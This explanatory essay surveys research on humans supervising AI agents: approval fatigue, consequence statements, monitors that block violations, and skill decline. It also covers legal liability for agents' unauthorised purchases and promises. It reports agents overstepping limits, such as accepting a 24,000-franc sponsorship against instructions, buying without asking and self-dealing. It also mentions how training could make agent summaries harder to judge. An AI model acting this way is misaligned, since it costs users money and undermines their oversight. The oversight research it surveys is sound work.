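If people struggle to notice mistakes, it may be better to involve them before the agent makes any. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved.

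Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but those strategies did not improve participants' success at stopping or correcting a problematic action to the same extent once it was visible. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure. According to Chen and colleagues, whether people intervened depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed a decision.

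Experienced users seem to have reached a similar conclusion about prevention. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight. Two of them, setting controls and planning together with the agent, take place before the agent has done anything wrong. The other two are watching the agent work and reviewing the result.

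A plan prevents only the errors that someone can foresee. Heyneman could have told the agent in advance that he had no money for fees, and that might have been enough. If he hadn't thought of it, he would have had to recognise the acceptance as a commitment when it appeared among the night's other messages.

### Whether oversight makes people worse at oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a stronger claim than any of these studies, which is that people become worse at supervising agents the longer they do it. In their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument has four steps:

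1. To supervise an agent well, a person has to pay attention, keep track of what it is doing and understand the work.
2. Automation gives people less practice at all of this. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.
3. Current agents add to the problem with repetitive requests, long records and confident explanations, which encourage quick approval.
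4. Companies may use people's approvals to train or evaluate their agents. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could produce agents whose plans and summaries are even easier to skim, and so harder to judge.

The results above indicate that approval is unreliable today, but they don't show that oversight itself is the cause. Yan's participants approved a lot of overreach in sessions that lasted about 11 minutes, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants missed errors within an hour. Neither group had time to lose skills, so people can evidently be poor reviewers from the start.

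The evidence for a decline over time is weaker. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful, but one interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on skill loss among heavy AI users, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. They describe the brain evidence as initial, and writing an essay is quite different from approving a purchase.

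A better test of whether oversight makes people worse at catching errors would follow the same people for months, plant known errors among their approval requests and count how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors as a safeguard, so that an employer can give reviewers a break or more training when they start to miss them.

The argument is also more convincing for some kinds of work than for others. A programmer who stops writing code may lose the ability to judge it, but Heyneman didn't need practice at arranging sponsorships to know that he couldn't pay 24,000 francs. When a decision concerns the principal's own money, plans or opinions, the main danger is that they don't notice what they are agreeing to, and lost expertise matters less.

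Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to take an action, which is often one step in a plan the person has to keep in mind. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing.

The second objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools can help, but argue that explanations can mislead people and that no interface can make up for an exhausting workload. The increased confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured is a good example of how explanations can mislead.

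The third objection is that well-aligned agents will eventually need no oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on future advances, and that agents flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always make some mistakes.

Several of their remedies suit a company better than a private individual. An employer can rotate reviewers, schedule breaks and make sure the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from it. Someone who uses an assistant to book restaurants has nobody to share the reviewing with, and always has an interest in getting the task done.

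### Fewer requests

Those who favour human approval can reply that most of these failures involve badly designed approval steps. They would ask people for approval less often, describe the consequences plainly and save the strictest checks for irreversible actions. Researchers have tested some of these changes.

In Yan's experiment, fewer requests did not lead to more careful decisions. Two of the groups received about ten requests instead of 18, and both approved a larger share of the overreach they were asked about. But that reduction is small compared with the hundreds of requests that lead people to switch approval off, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether fewer requests would relieve serious fatigue.

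Zhong and colleagues, who built the staging system YoloFS, reduced the number of approval requests by making more actions reversible. Besides holding file changes for the user, YoloFS shows the agent what each command did to the files, so that the agent can undo its own mistakes. It interrupts the user mainly when a command tries to reach a file that the existing rules don't cover, such as a private key, because reading a secret can't be undone. The request names the file, so the user learns much more from it than from a build command.

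On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as before (99%) and needed less interaction with the user. The agents also noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 further tasks where commands had hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job. These changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could reject them, but only if the user spotted the problem in the final list.

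### Plain statements of consequence

Yan's requests were already in plain language, yet more than a third of participants agreed to "permanently delete an old work timesheet". A clear description of the action is evidently not enough, and people may also need a reminder of what they originally asked for and how the action relates to it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that the approval request doesn't reveal. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is harmless, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it would break the user's instruction.

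Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, six of which violated the user's instructions. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, and each group used a different interface. The first interface gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined them to explain the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice records and would go to the auditor.

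| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Statement of consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the statement itself is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more. The statement saved people about five seconds per decision. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people made seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with the log and the same number with the statement.

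The statement of consequence added about 17 seconds to a decision compared with the short description, and caught another 31% of the unsafe requests. If 2% of an agent's requests were unsafe, the extra checking would save time overall only if the average error took more than about 45 minutes to fix. The extra time would be worthwhile for preventing an unaffordable sponsorship but not a wrongly archived email.

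The statement also made people refuse more harmless requests. If ten in 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, they would refuse about three more unsafe requests with the statement than with the short description, and about 58 more of the 990 harmless ones. In practice, people might also be less alert than the volunteers, who saw violations in half of their requests.

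A similar statement might have helped in the Davos case. Heyneman would have learned little from a request to approve "Sounds good, put us down for it", and much more from one that read, "This reply accepts a sponsorship for 24,000 francs." To write that sentence, a program would have to connect the reply to the organisers' earlier message. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that makes such connections for files and messages, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions by itself, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

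When an instruction is as clear as "summary totals only", automatically blocking any violation the monitor finds looks better than asking a person to decide. The two tests used different tasks, so the 5.0% is not directly comparable with the 24.2% of unsafe requests that people approved. People are more useful when the instruction is ambiguous or when they might want to make an exception.

### Stronger checks on actions nobody can undo

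Stricter checks on irreversible actions have the least evidence behind them. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools ask for additional confirmation when the user can't reverse an action. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. Neither study tested these ideas. The limited evidence suggests that a warning in the text would not be enough, since the request to delete the timesheet included the word "permanently". Moving the confirmation to a phone also brought no measurable benefit in Pollishetty and Cargill's experiments.

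A stronger check than pressing a button could be to have people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, which Mitchell and colleagues call pre-commitment. For example, the program could have asked Heyneman for the most he would pay for a speaking slot before showing him the organisers' offer. It could then have compared his answer with 24,000 francs, even if he was too tired to read the offer properly.

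None of these studies has tested pre-commitment on an agent's promises or purchases. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them think harder before accepting an AI's advice. Many users would probably turn the check off if it applied to every message, but few people accept offers worth thousands of francs often enough for one extra question to annoy them.

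## Who is bound and who pays when an agent commits wrongly

If nobody stops an unwanted commitment in time, the cost falls on the principal, the counterparty or the company that supplies the agent. Very little law deals specifically with AI agents, so courts and banks have to apply older rules about human agents, electronic contracts and payment cards. Under those rules, the principal will often have to pay for an unwanted purchase. The rules are much less clear when the agent has only made a promise.

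### How a human agent binds a principal

A human agent can bind a principal through actual authority, apparent authority or ratification. Actual authority is permission the principal really gave. It includes implied authority, which covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. In Riedl and Desai's courier example, the assistant may choose the courier company, and the principal can't refuse to pay the bill just because they hadn't named the company.

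Apparent authority protects outsiders who had no way of knowing that permission was missing. Suppose a furniture maker introduces Dana to customers as its sales manager but privately forbids her to accept orders above $10,000. A customer who doesn't know about the limit places a $15,000 order with her. The furniture maker must honour the order because its own conduct led the customer to believe that Dana could accept it. An agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority.

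Ratification is approval after the event. If an assistant books a hotel room without permission and the employer, knowing this, stays in the room, the employer has to pay for it. A principal can sometimes ratify a contract just by learning of it and saying nothing.

### Nobody to collect the $50 from

Agency law also makes human agents liable when they exceed their authority. Riedl and Desai explain that if an assistant may spend up to $100 on a courier and spends $150, the assistant owes the principal the extra $50. A counterparty who relied on an agent's false claim of authority can usually sue the agent too.

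An AI agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money to pay damages. It owes no duties of its own, and it never agreed to work under the principal's control, as a human agent must for the relationship to begin. If a court applied the rules for human agents unchanged and found that the AI agent had no authority of any kind, the principal would owe nothing and the counterparty would have no agent to sue.

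In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a commentary published by Stanford Law School, Stern and Greenwood warn that a company supplying an AI agent may itself become the customer's legal agent. The customer, who might otherwise have nobody to sue, could then sue the company. This gives companies a good reason to avoid the role.

Legal scholars disagree about how much agency law can contribute. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and penalties, will work on software. He proposes new rules based on inclusivity, visibility and liability, so that agents take account of people besides their users, outsiders can monitor what agents do, and someone is held responsible for the harm they cause.

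Riedl and Desai (2025) want developers to adopt two duties from agency law: loyalty to the user and disclosure of whom the agent acts for. They imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at one seller for $425 and at another for $450, and pays $450 because the agent's supplier has a deal with the second seller. The agent has stayed within its spending limit, but the user has lost $25 and may never find out.

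Desai and Riedl set out a fuller position in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026). They would use agency law only by analogy, to identify the harms to avoid, and rely largely on engineering to avoid them. Sellers' systems would reject invalid requests, training would teach agents loyalty, and explanations would help users correct an agent before or after it acts. They object that Kolt concentrates on harm to principals, overlooks the counterparty's need for protection in contracts, and offers principles too broad for engineers to build from. They also oppose legal personhood for software because companies could use it to escape liability.

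Their engineering proposals could prevent many losses, but they don't determine who pays for the rest. Kolt emphasises liability more, but deciding who pays the courier's extra $50 still requires a detailed rule.

### Contracts that no person has read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that, according to Stern and Greenwood, 49 US states have enacted. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to one without a person's review. The drafters mainly had preset programs in mind, but in their official comments they anticipated software that could act autonomously and said that courts could interpret the definition accordingly.

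Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. So a user can't escape a purchase merely because they were asleep when their agent and a shop's checkout completed it. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human.

But section 14 establishes only that a contract *can* be formed this way. Whether it binds a particular user depends on attribution. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The official comments describe a person's electronic agent as a tool and count its acts as the person's own. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

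Neither statute specifically covers a tool that does what its user told it not to do. A seller would argue that people are responsible for the tools they choose to use. The user would reply that an order placed against clear instructions was not their act. The seller has the stronger position if it could not have known about the instructions, which is usually the case.

### The right to undo an error

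Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo certain mistakes. Suppose a shopper wants one mug but accidentally types 100 into a shop's online ordering program, which is the shop's electronic agent. The shopper can get out of the order if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. On learning of the mistake, they must promptly tell the shop that they didn't mean to order 100 mugs and take reasonable steps to return them, and they must not have used or benefited from the mugs.

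If the shop had displayed "You are ordering 100 mugs. Continue?", the shopper would not have this right, because they would have had a chance to correct the number. Sellers therefore have a legal incentive to add a confirmation step. Under section 10, the parties can't change this rule by agreement.

Stern and Greenwood apply the rule to AI shopping assistants and advise companies to let customers review and correct purchases before they become final. If a customer has that opportunity and does nothing, the company can argue that the customer ratified the purchase. If the assistant offers no such opportunity, they say, the customer can reverse the transaction regardless of the company's disclaimers.

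That reading may be too generous to people who use their own agents. Section 10 covers an individual's error in dealing with *another person's* electronic agent. If the user correctly asked for one mug and their own agent ordered 100, the user made no error. The shop may also have shown its confirmation page to the agent rather than the user. The rule fits better when the assistant belongs to the shop, or perhaps when the user mistyped an instruction to an agent that a court regards as the provider's. Stern and Greenwood describe the implications as largely untested.

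A confirmation step can also shift the loss to the user without preventing the error. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action still approved about two-fifths of those that overreached.

Section 10 has another rule for parties who have agreed on a security procedure. If only one side follows it, that side can undo the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. For example, a user and a shop could agree that every order above $500 needs a code from the user's phone. If the shop then accepted a mistaken $2,500 order without the code, the user might be able to undo it. A court would still have to decide whether an agent's blunder counts as an error in a transmission between the parties, which is the kind the section covers.

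In other cases, the ordinary law of mistake applies. Stern and Greenwood imagine a customer who needs to attend a conference in Paris, Texas, but whose agent books a trip to Paris, France. Under the general US rule, she can escape the hotel contract only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, had a material adverse effect on her, and was not a risk she bore. The hotel must also have had reason to know of the mistake, unless enforcing the booking would be unconscionable. A French hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might if the agent had left a note saying that she was coming for the conference in Texas.

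The European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires online sellers to give consumers an effective way to find and correct input errors before they order. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, the order button must make clear that the consumer is agreeing to pay, or the order doesn't bind them. Neither directive mentions an AI agent that presses the button for someone.

The 2011 directive also lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. This is more useful than section 10 to someone whose agent buys the wrong thing, because it applies no matter who made the error. But it doesn't cover goods that spoil quickly, or accommodation, catering and leisure services for a specific date. So even in Europe, it would not have helped Geoffrey Fowler with his eggs, and it probably would not have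 helped Jason Yeh with his dinner reservation.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The airline chatbot mentioned earlier belonged to Air Canada. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked it about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused the application.

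In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, considered two defences. In one, Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read the correct policy on a page linked in the chatbot's answer. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it said in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, consisting of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

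The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement that a customer relied on, not the limits of an agent's authority. It was also a relatively easy case, because Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website, knew the correct policy and could have tested the answers, while the customer who lost money had no control over any of this.

With a consumer's own agent, the roles are reversed. The principal is an individual using another company's product, and the counterparty may be a large business with its own checks. The tribunal's reasoning could still count against consumers. The organisers at Davos could argue that Heyneman can't blame his agent, just as Air Canada couldn't blame its chatbot. Heyneman could answer that an airline can test its chatbot's replies, while he could only give his agent instructions.

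Some companies accept the loss without disputing it. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur whose AI software quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

### Whose act is it? Amazon v. Perplexity

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity that it did not allow the assistant in its store. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued, but in August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order.

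The outcome of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity depended on whether Perplexity or the user was "accessing" Amazon's computers. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The browser on the user's machine then communicates with Amazon. Amazon argued that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's because its servers directed them. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address and payment details at checkout, and said that any intent was the user's.

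In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Judge Smith wrote for the court that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user accesses Amazon with the tool's help. The court worried that Amazon's interpretation of the statute might expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

The ruling gives some support to the view that an agent's acts are its user's acts. That view helps people who want to shop with an agent, though a shop might also use it to hold them to an order they never wanted. But Smith limited the ruling to "access" under these laws and to the facts before the court, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including for negligence or other wrongs. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether an unauthorised purchase binds a user.

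On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). It filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It also blocked Muse, a Meta assistant, and told users that an unauthorised agent violates the conditions of use they agreed to. The August ruling had left Amazon free to regulate access through those conditions.

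A user can therefore authorise a purchase and still break the shop's rules by letting an agent make it. Amazon also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. If a shop can't tell that it is dealing with an agent, it has no reason to ask whether the agent is allowed to buy.

### The agent buys the wrong item

Suppose a user asks for running shoes in size 8, and the agent orders size 9 from a shop where the user has an account and a stored card. The purchase probably binds the user. The agent had permission to buy shoes, the shop delivered what the order specified, and an order for size 9 looks normal. The user would have a better argument if the agent had ordered 100 pairs, since the shop might then have had reason to suspect a mistake.

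A card dispute is unlikely to help, because these shoes arrived as agreed. US credit card law lets customers dispute a charge for goods that did not arrive as agreed, generally by writing to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that contains the error. In the United States, the shop's return policy is usually the best remedy. The federal "cooling-off rule", which gives buyers three days to cancel some sales, doesn't cover purchases made entirely online, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

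The provider's terms don't affect what the user owes the shop, because the shop is not a party to them. The terms matter if the user asks the provider to pay for the return. A clause that makes the user responsible for everything the agent does would be a serious obstacle to that claim, and hardly anyone would go to court over a return fee of a few dollars.

### The agent buys when told only to search

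In Luitel's example, an agent that was only supposed to find a shirt orders one. It had no actual authority to buy anything. The shop would argue that the agent had apparent authority, because the user gave it access to an account with a stored card. If the shop didn't know that an agent was involved, it would more likely argue that the order came from the user, who is responsible for the tool.

The user could weaken their position by keeping the shirt. If they wear it after learning that the agent ordered it without their authority, they have probably ratified the purchase. They would be safer telling the shop at once that they did not authorise the order, leaving the shirt in its packaging and asking how to return it.

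Whether a card dispute helps may depend on the type of card. US law caps a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use is unauthorised only if someone other than the cardholder makes it without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder receives no benefit from it. So a shop that can show the agent had apparent authority has a defence to the claim, even if the user never agreed to the purchase.

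For debit cards, the corresponding federal definition of an unauthorised transfer requires only a lack of *actual* authority. But it excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or access code to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. This exclusion may apply to a user who entered card details for an agent to use.

Both definitions also refer to a person. If a bank or court reasoned like the Ninth Circuit and treated the agent as a tool, it might conclude that the cardholder made the payment and no unauthorised person was involved. Congress wrote these rules with thieves, relatives and employees in mind, and how they apply to AI agents remains uncertain. A user disputing such a charge should describe what happened accurately and not say that a stranger stole the card.

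The user has a stronger complaint against the provider here than with the shoes, because the agent disregarded a plain instruction. OpenAI, for example, admitted that Operator made a mistake when it bought Fowler's eggs without asking. The provider's terms may limit what it has to pay, but Stern and Greenwood note that state attorneys general might investigate harmful errors as unfair or deceptive practices. That risk would be greater for a provider that had advertised its agent as always asking before buying.

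### The agent promises money in a message

Heyneman's agent accepted the Davos sponsorship against his instructions, so it had no actual authority. Apparent authority depends on what Heyneman himself did and what the businessman believed. If Heyneman let an assistant negotiate in his name, the businessman might reasonably have assumed that it could also agree terms. If the businessman thought he was texting Heyneman, the outcome would depend on whether the law treats the agent's message as Heyneman's own.

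It is impossible to tell whether Heyneman owed the 24,000 francs, because the published account omits what the businessman thought, what the messages contained and which country's law would apply. Heyneman was still sensible to tell the organisers promptly, because doing so made it harder to argue that he had ratified the deal and gave them a chance to limit their losses.

The amount at stake would depend on the type of claim. If the organisers sued for breach of contract, they would usually seek the fee, less any savings and any income from a replacement sponsor. If they could claim only for a misleading statement, they would usually seek what they lost by relying on it, such as the cost of printing Heyneman's name on a banner. That loss might be close to nothing if the sponsorship was cancelled the next morning.

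Heyneman couldn't have used a card dispute, since the organisers hadn't charged a card. If he had paid the fee afterwards to keep his slot, he would have authorised that payment himself. A clause in the agent provider's terms couldn't make the organisers collect from the provider or stop them from claiming against Heyneman. At most, the terms would determine whether he could recover some of his own loss from the provider.

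European rules on correcting input errors also offer less protection in a case like this, because the E-Commerce Directive doesn't apply them to contracts made exclusively by email or similar individual messages.

### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051, would give users a right to delegate their online activities to an agent and require large platforms to give registered agents access. The *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), released in June, would require these platforms to maintain interfaces through which an agent could manage a user's purchases, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user".

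According to the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill as introduced would give agents a separate access point, where a platform could apply security requirements and revoke an agent's access in appropriate cases. Platforms would report refusals to the FTC, which could review them. The bill would therefore be relevant to disputes like the one over Muse, although it doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and interact with a platform as if they were the user.

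Providers would have to register with the FTC and certify that they comply with duties to follow the user's instructions and expectations, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, and use the care of an ordinarily prudent person. According to Biometric Update, the June draft would not let a provider remove these duties through a contract, its terms of service or the user's consent. If a provider's deal with a seller led its agent to pay $450 for an item available for $425, the agent would probably violate the ban on self-dealing.

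The bill would create duties, but Davis Wright Tremaine says it doesn't address when an agent legally binds its user, or how users, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss from an unauthorised act. The firm gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The FTC could seek civil penalties from a provider that breaks the rules, but those penalties wouldn't by themselves get the booking refunded.

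When the firm published its analysis, the bill was before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where the firm expected it to change. Unless Congress passes the bill, providers have these duties only if they take them on by contract or already owe them under other laws.

### Who should bear the loss

The argument for holding the user responsible is that they chose the agent, benefit from it and know what they want. They can set a spending cap or withhold a card number, while a shop can't see their instructions. If users could cancel any order by saying "my agent did it", some would say so to get out of purchases they regretted. Shops might then charge more or refuse agents altogether.

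But users can't inspect or repair the model, and the evidence shows that they miss many errors even when an agent asks for their approval. It therefore seems fairer to hold users responsible for their own choices, such as setting a cap too high, than for an agent's failure to follow a clear instruction.

Providers are better placed to prevent that kind of failure. A provider can add a check before every purchase, study errors across all its users and correct them for everyone. It can also spread the cost of errors, so that no single customer bears it. If one order in 500 goes wrong and costs $60 to put right, the average cost is 12 cents an order, which most customers would hardly notice in the price.

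Providers can fairly object that they don't control how users write instructions. Someone who asks for "a good hotel" and dislikes the price hasn't necessarily found a defect, and full compensation might encourage careless requests. It may also be unclear which company is the provider. Stern and Greenwood found that many language model suppliers use contracts to shift liability to the companies that build shopping agents with their models. Users of a freely available program such as OpenClaw may have configured the agent themselves, and there may be no company with a duty to pay.

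Davis Wright Tremaine advises businesses to settle liability in their contracts with agent suppliers. An individual who clicks "I agree" can't negotiate terms, which is a reason for legislators to set minimum protections that terms of service can't remove. A reasonable minimum would make the provider pay when its records show that the agent broke an explicit instruction or skipped a confirmation the provider had promised. This would also give providers a reason to keep good records, if missing records counted against them.

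Merchants have the weakest connection to the agent's error, since they didn't choose the agent and may not know it exists. But they profit from agents' orders and can often reduce the damage with little loss or effort. A shop loses little by taking back an unopened shirt, and it can ask a household to confirm an order for 100 mugs before packing them. Merchants have a weaker claim to the money if they ignored an obvious mistake, or if they accepted an order without a signed mandate after agreeing to require one.

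Counterparties who receive promises can also check them before relying on them. Before reserving a sponsor's place because of a text message, an organiser can ask the person to sign a short agreement, as many already do for large sums. If the law made expensive promises hard to enforce without the person's signature, organisers would have a reason to ask for one. Requiring a signature would be excessive for a haircut or a table for two, where checking could cost more than the occasional missed appointment.
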